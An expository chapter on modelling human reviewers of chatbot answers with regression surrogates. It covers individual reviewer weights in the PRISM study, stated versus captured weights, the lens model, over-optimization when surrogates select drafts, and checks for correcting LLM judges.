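| A rule nobody has thought of | Agreement below the noise ceiling | Boosting with the same cues and the same training target |

A negative result from any of these tests means little if the test was too weak to detect the rule. The analyst can check this by simulating reviewers, as she did for the weights, but making them follow a known rule. She calculates each rating from the lower of the accuracy and clarity scores, adds realistic noise, and counts how often her test detects the rule.

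## Modelling individual reviewers and checking against what they say

A cue can also get a weight near zero because reviewers disagree about it. Suppose Ruth and Karl rate the same 100 answers. Ruth adds 10 points for each standard deviation of extra length, Karl subtracts 10, and the remaining variation in each reviewer's ratings has a standard deviation of 10. A regression on Ruth's ratings alone explains half their variance and orders about 75% of pairs of answers as she does, and a regression on Karl's does equally well. A pooled model of both reviewers gives length a weight of zero and orders 50% of pairs correctly. An analyst who sees only the pooled model can't tell whether the reviewers disagree about length or ignore it.

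The pooled weight also depends on how many answers each reviewer rates. If Ruth rates 300 answers and Karl 100, the weight on length becomes 5, which matches neither reviewer's own weight.

### Partial pooling

The obvious remedy is a separate regression for each reviewer, but a person who has judged only a few answers gets very unreliable weights. Partial pooling is a compromise. The analyst starts from each reviewer's own estimate and moves it towards the group's average, and she moves it further when the estimate is less precise:

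$$\tilde{w}_i = \bar{w}+\lambda_i(\hat{w}_i-\bar{w}), \qquad \lambda_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE_i^2}$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is the weight estimated from reviewer $i$'s own judgments, $SE_i$ is its standard error, $\bar{w}$ is the group's average weight, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the reviewers' true weights. The analyst estimates $\tau$ from how much more the individual weights vary than their standard errors alone would explain.

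Suppose the average weight on length is 6 points, $\tau$ is 4, and Karl's own judgments give −2. If his standard error is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.94 and his partially pooled weight is −1.5. The pooled weight rises to 2 with a standard error of 4, and to 5.2 with a standard error of 12. Partial pooling lowers the average error across many reviewers but makes the estimates worse for unusual ones. If Karl really does dislike long answers, the model will still predict that he likes them at either of the larger standard errors, until he has judged many more answers.

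### What PRISM can say about individuals

Chen and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the PRISM ratings, allowing each weight to vary between people and between one person's conversations. They first divided each rating by the spread of that participant's ratings, so that someone who used the whole slider would not seem to care more about everything. On this scale, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, and about 10% had a length weight roughly twice the average or more.

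Participants also differed in how they weighted refusals, coherence, informational density, and lists and headings. Their weights on relevance hardly differed (a standard deviation of 0.002), although that weight varied between conversations. The weight on length varied as much between a single person's conversations as it did between people.

The differences in the length weight are unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues compared a model in which people can differ with one in which they can't, using a statistic that grows as the evidence for differences gets stronger. The statistic was 103 for length, but never exceeded 5.7 in 100 simulated datasets where people did not differ. The standard deviation stayed at about 0.17 after the researchers accounted for some people habitually writing long prompts, so that habit does not explain the differences.

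But the researchers could learn almost nothing about any particular person from the study. When they split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights in each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average. The median participant had six conversations, so each half usually contained three.

Data can show that people differ without reliably showing how any one person differs. If 1,396 coins are each tossed six times, and half of them land heads 60% of the time and half 40%, the head counts will have a variance of about 1.8, compared with 1.5 for fair coins. With so many coins, that gap is far too large to be chance, so the coins clearly differ. But sorting them by their six tosses will put only 68% in the right group, and the number of heads in a coin's first three tosses correlates just 0.11 with the number in its last three.

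The individual weights in PRISM are even noisier. When Chen and colleagues simulated participants whose weights differed as much as the fitted model implied, the length weights from the two halves correlated at 0.044, so the error in each half had about 22 times the variance of the real differences. When they simulated participants who did not differ, the correlation was 0.001. The actual correlation for length, 0.018, is consistent with either case, so the evidence for stable differences comes from the fitted model. A cruder method with fewer assumptions put the variance of the length weight between −10 and 20 squared rating points, a range that includes zero and only just includes the fitted model's estimate of about 19.

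If doubling the number of conversations halves the error variance, a simulated correlation of 0.044 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.08 for a length weight estimated from all six conversations. Partial pooling would then keep only 8% of the distance between a person's own estimate and the average. A reliability of 0.5 would require roughly 65 conversations per person, perhaps fewer because estimates from three conversations are especially erratic.

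Unsurprisingly, then, personal weights did not help predict which answers people would prefer. Chen and colleagues estimated them from a participant's other conversations, pulled them towards the pooled weights, and found that pairwise accuracy changed by −0.02 percentage points (95% interval −0.18 to 0.14). The largest possible gain was also small. If the cues are roughly uncorrelated, knowing everyone's length weight exactly would add about 3% to the explained variance, or one percentage point of pairwise accuracy. Knowing all twelve weights exactly would add less than three points.

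No other personal information did much better. Participants' written comments on their other conversations and their record of liking particular chatbots each raised accuracy by 0.13 points, though the interval for the chatbot record included zero. Demographic information and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 points, presumably because the regression fitted patterns that did not hold for new people.

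Personal weights slightly reduced the squared error of the predicted ratings, probably because some people use more of the slider than others. Doubling all of a person's weights spreads out the predicted ratings without changing their order.

### Personal models and their baselines

Other researchers have used more powerful models than a regression to predict or please individuals. How well these personal models seem to work depends heavily on what they were compared with.

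Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of a language model on the PRISM preferences. One learned from everyone's preferences together. The other also learned a short code for each participant, built from components that all participants shared. When the 530 participants returned, they talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to one that had a description of them in its instructions.

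The personal version scored 5.78 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale, and the version trained on everyone's preferences scored 4.33 points higher, so the personal codes added only about 1.5 points. That difference was statistically significant in the ratings, but not when participants ranked the models after their conversations. The model with the written description did worse than the original, largely because its answers were shorter.

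The model was tested two years after participants gave the preferences it was trained on, which is a long gap. However, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with their own old statements, so this is weak evidence about whether their weights on particular cues had changed.

A language model can also learn about a reviewer from examples in its prompt. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could call a pair neutral. The researchers showed a language model up to eight of an annotator's judgments and asked it to predict others. Some prompts included explanations the annotator had spoken while watching a replay of their own work.

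With eight explained examples, one model's accuracy on harmlessness reached 58.1%, 9.9 points higher than without examples. This was the largest gain; the average across all versions tested was 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. Examples from the target annotator also worked better than examples from other annotators, by 2.8 and 4.4 points on the pairs where the researchers could compare them, so the model was learning something about the individual.

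The method may not have learned much about what each annotator valued. He and colleagues also tried a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent label, whatever the answers say. Their method was 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. An annotator who labels half of all pairs neutral is fairly easy to predict without reading the answers. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method still predicted the right label about 36% of the time. The researchers count this as evidence that it captured something about the individual, since a rule that follows the majority would always be wrong in these cases, but guessing at random among three labels would be right 33% of the time.

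The closest relative of policy capturing is the reward-feature model of Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. It predicts choices with the usual logistic formula, except that a neural network learns the cues:

$$P(\text{person } h \text{ chooses A}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{hj}\,[\phi_j(A)-\phi_j(B)]\Big)$$

Each $\phi_j$ is a learned cue that all reviewers share, and $w_{hj}$ is person $h$'s weight on it. As before, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The network learns the cues from many people's choices. For a new person, the researchers keep the cues fixed and fit only the weights by ordinary logistic regression.

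Their main experiments used simulated reviewers who weighed four scores, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. When most of the 120 reviewers cared about one score each, they agreed so often that a pooled model predicted two of three new reviewers about as well as the personal model did. The researchers then created reviewers in opposed groups, with one group disliking each quality that another liked. The pooled model did no better than chance, as with Ruth and Karl, while the personal model did about as well as before. With ten choices from each new reviewer, the personal model beat two large language models given the same examples for two of the three reviewers and matched them for the third.

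Ten choices are very informative here because each simulated reviewer always chose the answer with the higher weighted sum. People are much less consistent. In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used eight existing reward models as the reviewers and kept only the pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. The personal model matched or beat the pooled one on those pairs. These experiments are good evidence that individual weights matter when reviewers are consistent and strongly opposed. The PRISM participants, by contrast, were inconsistent, and most of them liked longer answers.

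### Asking reviewers for their weights

If a reviewer has made too few judgments for the analyst to estimate his weights, the analyst could ask him how important each cue is to his judgments. His answers are his stated weights.

Hoffman had judges divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each had mattered to them. He preferred this to an interview because the judges put their own impressions into numbers, so no one else had to interpret them. The judges were generally comfortable with the task, even when they thought their real method was more complicated than a weighted sum. Hoffman then compared the points with each cue's relative weight, which is its share of the variance that the regression explained.

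A weighted sum had predicted one of his two judges of intelligence almost perfectly and the other less well. The less predictable judge gave the cues points that closely matched the regression weights, while the almost perfectly predictable judge was noticeably wrong about three of the nine cues. So a good fit is no evidence that a reviewer can describe how he judges. However, two judges are too few to show which pattern is more common.

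Hoffman also remarked that a computer could reproduce Psychologist D's sociability ratings better than D could by applying his own stated weights. The comparison is a little unfair to D because the computer's weights were fitted to those same ratings by least squares. A fairer test would fit the weights to some of his ratings and compare the fitted and stated weights on the rest.

A reviewer and an analyst may also mean different things by importance. Suppose Ruth gives accuracy 70 of her 100 points. If nearly all the answers she sees are accurate, accuracy will have a small relative weight, but she may still be right about how much it matters to her. A better check would be to ask her for a trade-off rate, such as how many extra words would make up for one wrong claim, and compare it with the ratio of the captured weights.

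According to Chen and colleagues, later research on self-insight, or how well people know their own weights, shows that the weights people report only partly match their captured weights, and that the size of the match depends on how researchers measure it. They cite two standard works, Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 comparison of methods for studying judgment and Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992).

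### Priorities and ratings in PRISM

PRISM provides a large test of this for chatbot answers, because its participants stated their priorities in the opening survey. They rated almost everything as important. On a scale from 0 to 100, helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89, and 33 of the 1,396 participants gave all seven qualities the same rating. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, subtracting each person's average from their seven ratings and dividing by the spread of those ratings.

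They then let the weight on each quality depend on the priority that the person gave it:

$$\text{weight of person } i \text{ on quality } k = \beta_k+\gamma_k S_{ik}$$

$S_{ik}$ is the person's relative priority for the quality. If people who say they value factuality also reward it more, $\gamma_k$ is positive. This approach doesn't need a reliable weight for any one person, because it estimates a trend across all of them.

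But how much of each quality does an answer have? The researchers tried three ways of measuring it and averaged $\gamma$ over the seven qualities:

| Measure of the quality | Average $\gamma$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One text proxy, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| A composite of all twelve text cues, fitted to people's perceptions of the quality | 0.33 | 0.14 |
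| A profile of the chatbot that wrote the answer, based on other people's perceptions | 0.85 | 0.23 |

With text proxies, most of which had turned out to be poor measures of the qualities they were named for, people's priorities seemed unrelated to their ratings. With profiles, the two were connected, as people who gave factuality relatively high priority also gave relatively high ratings to chatbots that other participants had found factual. To keep the test fair, the researchers built the composites and profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

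Chatbots that people find factual also tend to seem helpful and well written, so the profile for any one of these qualities could reflect general quality. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, the average $\gamma$ dropped to −0.06, which suggests that people were responding to the quality they had named. Removing general quality from the profiles left an average of 0.29, compared with 0.93 for the full profiles tested alone. The link between people's stated priorities and those specific qualities is therefore real but much weaker than the main estimate implies.

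The composites fall between the other two and can't be clearly distinguished from either with this data. They are also much less reliable than the profiles. Each profile averages many people's perceptions, while a composite predicts one person's perception of one answer, and those predictions were poor (correlations between 0.01 and 0.12). So part of the gap between 0.33 and 0.85 may come from averaging.

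Profiles are also limited for policy capturing because they describe chatbots, so an analyst can't use them to identify which properties of an answer people rewarded. They were no use for prediction either, since adding priorities and profiles to the pooled model changed pairwise accuracy by 0.02 points.

### Requests for shorter answers

The survey had no question about length, the cue with the largest weight, but participants brought it up in the comments they wrote after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used rules to pick out requests for shorter or longer answers. At least 7% of participants asked for a shorter answer at some point, and at least 24% for a longer one. The true numbers are probably higher, because a person who checked a sample of the comments found that the rules missed about four out of five such requests.

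For each rated conversation, the researchers scored the participant by the share of their other conversations that included requests for shorter answers, minus the share that included requests for longer ones. Participants with higher scores gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation, compared with an average weight of 5.56. Someone who had asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a length weight about 1.2 points below that of someone who had asked for neither.

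The pattern also held when the score included only earlier conversations, so the requests came before the ratings they helped to predict. A request had no detectable connection with the length weight of the conversation it was made in. This makes it unlikely that participants were only explaining ratings they had just given.

Reviewers' relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about the length weight. An analyst who wants to know whether someone likes long answers should therefore ask about length rather than how much they value helpfulness or factuality.

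### Why stated and captured weights disagree

A reviewer's stated weights may differ from the captured ones because the analyst measured the wrong cues or estimated the weights too imprecisely to check what the reviewer says. The mismatch alone therefore doesn't show that he misunderstands how he makes his judgments.

Imprecision alone can produce a large mismatch. If stated weights have a reliability of 0.8 and captured ones 0.08, as for length in PRISM, then even people with perfect self-knowledge would show a correlation of only

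$$\sqrt{0.8\times0.08}\approx 0.25$$

between the two. An analyst can check for this by estimating each reviewer's weights from two halves of his judgments before comparing them with anything. Imprecision is a poor explanation for the 0.00 that Chen and colleagues found with text proxies, however, because their method did not use individual estimates. Noisy ratings make $\gamma$ less certain without pushing it towards zero, and its standard error was only 0.09.

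Bad cues explain that result better, since the same priorities and ratings gave 0.85 with a different measure of the qualities. Participants' reasons for their choices also fit this explanation. After each conversation, they rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. These importance ratings were closely tied to how much of the quality they had perceived (a standardized coefficient of 0.55) and barely related to the matching text proxy (0.01). A person who says "I chose it because it was factual" may be accurately reporting that the answer seemed factual, without knowing that its length made it seem so.

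The reasons were also consistent. Averages from two halves of a person's conversations correlated between 0.55 and 0.76, whereas the captured weights hardly correlated at all. But people can be consistently wrong about themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005) in which people explained choices they had never made. PRISM participants also gave their reasons and perceptions at the same time, about an answer they had already chosen, so they may have adjusted one to suit the other.

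Hoffman's more predictable judge is a more likely case of poor self-knowledge. The cues in the model were the same nine numbers he saw, so the analyst and the judge were describing the same things. With 100 profiles and such a close fit, the standard error of each standardized weight was probably around 0.03 to 0.05, unless the cues were very highly correlated, so noise is unlikely to explain large discrepancies between the fitted weights and his own account. It is still uncertain whether relative weights measure what he understood by importance.

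There is also some evidence that reviewers' own explanations help predict their judgments. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding annotators' spoken explanations to their past judgments raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Recordings of what the annotators had clicked on and for how long made the predictions worse.

To settle a particular disagreement, an analyst can edit the answers. Suppose Karl says that he cares about accuracy, but the regression indicates that he cares about length. She can show him the original answer beside a version of the same length with one claim made false, and then beside a version that makes the same claims in twice as many words. If he rejects the false versions more often than the padded ones, he was right about himself in the cases she tested. She will need a fair number of pairs, because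 Karl's choices are inconsistent.

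## Using the surrogate in place of reviewers

Karl's inconsistency is also a reason to consider replacing him with a regression, which always gives the same answer the same score and costs almost nothing to run once fitted. Whether it can replace him depends on why the developer wants his ratings.

A researcher may want to know which answers people like. The surrogate should then reproduce the reviewers' stable opinions, and any departure from them is an error. Or she may want to know which answers are correct, and ask reviewers because she has no quicker way to find out. In that case their ratings are only evidence of correctness, and the surrogate may be more accurate than the reviewers it imitates.

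### When the model is more accurate than the person

Suppose Karl rates how likely each answer is to be correct, and an expert later checks them all. The analyst fits one regression to Karl's ratings and another to the expert's findings, using the same cues. After she standardizes both, each is the sum of a prediction and an error:

$$y_s = \hat{y}_s + u_s, \qquad y_e = \hat{y}_e + u_e$$

The subscript $s$ stands for the subject, who is Karl, and $e$ for the environment, which here means the truth about the answers. Least squares makes both errors uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both predictions. The covariance between Karl's ratings and the truth then has only two parts, one from the predictions and one from the errors. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so

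$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is Karl's accuracy, the correlation between his ratings and the truth. $R_s$ is the correlation between his ratings and his surrogate's predictions, and $R_e$ is the correlation between the truth and the predictions of a regression fitted to the truth. $G$ is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, which is high when Karl weighs the cues much as he should. $C$ is the correlation between the two regressions' errors, which is positive when Karl picks up something valid that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

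This is the lens model equation, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd published in 1964 and Tucker put into this form the same year. To get the surrogate's accuracy, replace Karl's ratings with the predictions. These follow the formula perfectly, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second term disappears:

$$r_m = G R_e$$

Comparing the two equations, Goldberg concluded that the model is more accurate than the person when

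$$G R_e(1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is the accuracy the person loses by departing from his own weights, and the right side is the accuracy he gains when he has a good reason to depart from them.

Goldberg tested this on Meehl's 29 clinicians and 861 patients, with the hospitals' diagnoses as the truth:

| | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | $C$ | Accuracy of the judge | Accuracy of the model |
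|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clinician | .68 | .46 | .77 | .08 | .28 | .31 |
| Average judgment of all 29 | .72 | .46 | .89 | .13 | .35 | .33 |

For the typical clinician, the equations give .68 × .46 = .31 for the model and .24 + .05 = .29 for the person. The reported .28 is an average over 29 people, so it need not match .29 exactly. With these values, $C$ would have to exceed about .13 for the clinician to outperform the model.

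86% of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they described. When Goldberg fitted each model to 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, the model was more accurate than the clinician in 72% of comparisons. But the gains in accuracy were small, averaging .03 and never exceeding .07. In one of the seven groups of patients, the typical clinician was clearly more accurate than his model (.20 versus .13).

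Modelling the group's average judgment did not improve on the average itself. Averaging had already removed much of the random error, which raised $R_s$ to .89, and it had kept the valid part of the judgments that a weighted sum misses. The plain average was also more accurate than the model of a typical clinician. A developer who already has many ratings of each answer should therefore average them. A model of that average would be a little less accurate here, but it would save her from collecting more ratings.

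Someone who knows the correct answers for a fair number of cases should fit a regression to those answers instead of to the reviewers' judgments. A simple formula that Goldberg had derived from the actual diagnoses correlated .44 with them, compared with .39 for the most accurate clinician and .43 for the most accurate of the 29 models of clinicians.

Rating chatbot answers suits a surrogate less well than Meehl's task did, because his clinicians saw only information that the regression also had. A reviewer reads the whole answer and may notice a contradiction that no cue measures, which raises $C$. If $G$ is .6, $R_e$ is .4, $R_s$ is .5 and $C$ is .3, the surrogate's accuracy is .24 and the reviewer's is .36.

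### Errors that a model keeps

A surrogate removes a reviewer's random errors but keeps the systematic ones, because they are built into its weights. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes an early example. In 1917, Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn, as they did each spring to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed, and a regression followed their ratings closely, but its predictions had only a small correlation with the yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear.

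This corresponds to a low $G$ in the equation. When $G$ is low, perfect consistency can't help much, and neither can averaging several experts who make the same mistake. If $G$ is negative, consistency makes the judgments worse, because a reviewer who tends to prefer wrong answers is sometimes right by accident, and his surrogate is right less often. Armstrong gives the example of journal referees who are biased against surprising findings, and writes that researchers with such findings should hope the system is unreliable.

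High agreement between a surrogate and its reviewer doesn't rule this out. Goldberg found no relationship between this agreement ($R_s$) and a clinician's accuracy, and he knew of no sure way to identify the best clinician without the diagnoses.

Armstrong found 11 published comparisons between models and people in fields such as education, personnel and finance. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two. That is a good record, although studies in which the model was less accurate may have been harder to publish. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a later meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), gathered lens model statistics from 249 tasks and examined when replacing judges with their models is worthwhile. Armstrong recommends models where judgments are unreliable but have some validity, and where data on outcomes are missing or poor. These conditions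 follow from the equation.

### New systems and optimized outputs

Goldberg's new patients came from the same hospitals as the old ones, but a developer usually wants a surrogate to judge outputs from a system that didn't exist when she fitted the surrogate. The cues may be related differently in those outputs. In the earlier example, the agreement between a length-based surrogate and reviewers fell from 67% to 46% of pairs when a new chatbot padded its weak answers.

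The danger is greater if she uses the surrogate to choose or train the outputs. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a kind of padding that the surrogate overrates so much that the draft outscores any normal one. If users see one random draft, they get the padding 1% of the time. If the chatbot writes several drafts and users see the one with the highest surrogate score, they get the padding 15% of the time with 16 drafts and 92% of the time with 256. The padding is too rare to have much effect on the surrogate's agreement with reviewers, but choosing the highest score selects a padded draft whenever there is one. Training a model to raise its surrogate score has much the same effect. AI researchers call this over-optimization.

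A surrogate with only a few weights might be harder to exploit than a large reward model, since it has fewer chances to learn coincidences in the data. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) tested this with language models that are now long outdated. Its compositional models use logistic regression to predict people's choices from the expert-written qualities mentioned earlier. The paper compared them with a standard reward model trained on the same data.

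Measuring over-optimization required a "true" score for every draft, so an existing reward model labeled the training pairs in place of the reviewers. Both kinds of model were then fitted to these labels and used to pick the best of a growing number of drafts, up to 256. As the number of drafts grew, each model increasingly overrated its pick relative to the score from the labeling model. The gap was smaller for the compositional models and appeared at a larger number of drafts.

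In another test, Go and colleagues fitted each kind of model twice, on separate halves of the data, and used one copy to pick the best draft. The second copy agreed with the first much more closely when the models were compositional. This supports the idea that models with fewer weights fit less of the noise in their data. But having fewer weights doesn't protect against an omitted cue, because two copies that leave out factual accuracy can both rate a fluent but false draft highly.

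Go and colleagues asked Claude 2, another language model, to compare each model's pick from 16 drafts with a random draft. On HH-RLHF, Claude 2 preferred the compositional model's pick 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a standard reward model built on the same network. On the second dataset, the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers acknowledge that no person judged these picks. The study is fair evidence that a few weights are more stable when used to select drafts, but it doesn't show whether people would have liked the results better.

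### Checking each new system

The direct remedy is to have people judge a fresh sample of the new system's outputs. The residual for each output is the human rating minus the surrogate's prediction. With $m$ outputs, the mean residual and its standard error are

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-\hat{y}_i), \qquad SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If the mean is more than about two standard errors from zero, the surrogate is too generous or too harsh to this system, and its average score for the system is wrong.

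In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) require a surrogate to pass this test before it is reused on each new system. In their main experiment, they used cheap scores from a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the surrogate. They fitted a curve that converted these to the scores of a far more expensive model, GPT-5, using Llama 3.3 70B's answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. They then tested the curve on four other systems. It passed for the same model run again, the same model with different instructions, and a larger model. It failed for a system designed to give unhelpful answers, which it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

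GPT-5 stood in for the reviewers throughout, so the experiment shows that the check works statistically but provides little evidence about human judgment. The unhelpful system was also easy to detect. In a subtler case, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065 on programming tasks. Such bias is a particular concern when the same model writes the outputs and scores the cues.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 fresh judgments per system. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 20 on a 100-point scale, 50 judgments give a margin of error of about 5.5 points and 200 give about 2.8. A surrogate whose scores average five points too high could therefore still pass the test with 50 judgments. Neither sample is large enough to compare two systems that the developer expects to differ by three points. Several people should supply the judgments, because one unusually strict reviewer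 would shift every residual in the same direction.

The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. If the surrogate overrates long answers by ten points and underrates an equal number of short ones by ten, the mean residual is zero, but each score is ten points off. Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting the outputs into ten groups by predicted score and checking the mean residual in each. The analyst can do the same by length or by type of request, although each group then has only a few judgments.

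The fresh judgments can do more than pass or fail the surrogate. The analyst can add the mean residual to the surrogate's average score:

$$\text{estimated average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j-\hat{y}_j)$$

The first sum covers all $n$ outputs, and the second covers the random sample of $m$ that people judged. If the surrogate's average is 68 and people rate the sampled outputs an average of three points below its predictions, the estimate is 65. This corrects the average for the system but not the scores of individual outputs.

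It also shows how much work the surrogate saves. Suppose there are 5,000 outputs, and people rate 200 of them. If the surrogate explains 25% of the variance in the ratings, roughly what the PRISM regression explained within conversations, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 260 human ratings alone. If it explains 80%, the equivalent is about 860 ratings. A weak surrogate therefore saves little work, given the human ratings still needed to correct its errors.

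### Deciding whether a change is an improvement

Developers often use automatic scores to decide whether to release a new version of a product. Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) that agreement with people on single outputs doesn't justify this. The relevant evidence, in Schultzberg's view, is whether past changes that raised the automatic score also improved the team's target outcome in live experiments on users. Each change counts as one observation, however many outputs the team scored, so there may be no such evidence even for a surrogate fitted to 30,000 ratings.

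If an automatic judge is slightly less accurate on one version of a model than on another, it can reverse the result of a comparison between them. Suppose the new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. It also passes 5% of the bad answers from both. The measured share of good answers then falls by 0.25 percentage points, although the true share rose by two. Scoring more answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Human ratings of answers from both versions would reveal the difference in the judge's accuracy.

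Schultzberg uses a team's past changes to build a rule for whether to release a new version, drop it, or test it on users. In his illustration, true changes in the automatic score account for 60% of the variance in true changes in the outcome, and the team accepts a 10% risk of releasing something that doesn't help. Even with this fairly strong relationship, the team would release 14% of changes, drop 6% and test the other 80% on users.

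The rule also has to be estimated from many past changes. In simulations with the same strength of relationship and a 5% limit on harmful or useless releases, rules estimated from 100 past changes exceeded the limit 20% of the time, compared with 6% for rules estimated from 400.

He also applied the method to 183 headline changes on Upworthy, a media site that had tested its headlines on readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Changes in the ratings explained only about 2% of the variance in changes in clicks, and the rule sent all 183 to a live test. Because clarity is different from appeal, this result is little evidence about automatic scores in general, but it is a useful example of the rule requiring a live test when the ratings give no basis for a decision.

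Once a team adopts such a rule, it stops learning how the changes it releases or drops without testing would have performed in a live test. The relationship between score and outcome could then weaken without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of those changes to a live test anyway. A developer who replaces reviewers with a surrogate has the same problem and can address it by sending people a random share of the outputs that the surrogate would have handled alone.

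### Correcting a language-model judge

Many developers ask a language model to rate the outputs instead of measuring cues. A regression can then adjust the model's ratings to bring them closer to human ones.

In *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a critique of each output and gives it a score. The researchers convert the critique into an embedding and fit a regression that predicts human ratings from the embedding and the original score. With about 860 human ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale, this regression cut the mean squared error of Prometheus, a model built for judging, from 6.35 to 2.63.

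But the correlation with the human ratings barely moved, from .317 to .323. These numbers also put a limit on how well a trivial rule would have done. The variance of the human ratings can be at most

$$\frac{2.63}{1-.323^2} \approx 2.9$$

because otherwise no predictions with that correlation could have an error as low as 2.63. A rule that gave every summary the average human rating would therefore have had an error of about 2.9 or less. Most of the improvement came from learning where people's ratings lie on the scale, and very little from learning which summaries they preferred. This is still useful to someone who wants to block every output that people would rate below 3, but hardly at all to someone who wants to pick the better of two.

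The results were sometimes stronger for choices between two answers. On one dataset, a version of the method raised Prometheus's accuracy from 64.8% to 78.3%. But that dataset pairs good answers with deliberately flawed ones and doesn't record people's preferences.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, correct the judge with named cues. They assume that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge gives some cues too much or too little credit. Solving for the human score gives

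$$z_{\text{human}} = \frac{z_{\text{judge}}-\gamma_1x_1-\gamma_2x_2-\dots}{\beta}$$

The $x$'s are cues such as length, and each $\gamma$ is how much more credit the judge gives a cue than people do. The constant $\beta$ adjusts for how strongly the judge's scores respond to quality. The researchers estimate $\beta$ and the $\gamma$'s by fitting a form of logistic regression for ordered ratings to the human judgments. Even with no cues in the equation, between 20 and 320 human judgments were enough to improve on the raw scores of six language-model judges on average.

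The embeddings that Sahoo and colleagues use can correct for things nobody has named, while the method of Maia Polo and colleagues shows the analyst what it is correcting. Its $\gamma$'s have the usual weaknesses of weights estimated from unedited answers. Both methods adjust a judge to match human verdicts, so they will also move it towards people's mistakes. Both need to be checked again for each new system, because a correction fitted to old outputs can go out of date, as any surrogate can.

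The largest and most consistent difference between the judges and people was in how they weighted length. All six judges gave long answers less credit than people did, on both datasets. Language-model judges have a reputation for favouring length, which length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for, but a judge can favour long answers and still favour them less than people do. Removing that judge's preference for length would move its verdicts further from human ones.

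### What each use requires

Using a surrogate to audit what ratings reward requires the least evidence, because the reviewers stay in place. To find out what a model might learn from a set of votes, a developer needs cues that predict held-out votes and whose weights keep the same sign in a second batch. To claim that a cue influences people, the developer also needs answers edited to change only that cue. People should re-examine the results when the surrogate's weights shift with a new set of prompts, or when the answers it predicts worst share a feature that no cue measures.

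The usual way to adjust for length is to fit a logistic regression to reviewers' choices and then set the difference in length to zero. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of that. At equal length, A's lead would be 0.11, and it would win about 53% of the time. But if half of the weight on length comes from reviewers crediting the extra content in longer answers, only 0.15 should be subtracted, and A would win about 56% of the time.

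The analyst has to find out how much people reward length itself, for example by having them compare answers with padded versions that add no content. She also has to decide whether she wants to know which model people prefer or which they would prefer at equal length, and publish the unadjusted ranking alongside the length-adjusted one. If the two rankings put different models first, and the padding test can't settle how much to subtract for length, people should compare the models again on answers of similar length.

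When a surrogate is used for screening, it sorts a large number of outputs and people see only some of them. Overall agreement is poor evidence for this use, because a surrogate can agree with reviewers on most outputs and still pass some that they would reject for a serious fault. The developer should have people judge a random sample of the outputs that the surrogate passed. If they find no serious faults in 300, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed outputs have one. That may be fine for choosing drafts to edit, but on a service that gives a million answers a day, it could still mean nearly 10,000 seriously faulty answers daily.

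Anyone who replaces reviewers with a surrogate should have people check samples of both the outputs it accepts and the outputs it rejects, since otherwise nobody will notice the good ones it throws away. The highest acceptable rate of each kind of error should be set before starting. If either sample exceeds its limit, reviewers must go back to judging every output. The sampling must continue for as long as the surrogate is in use.

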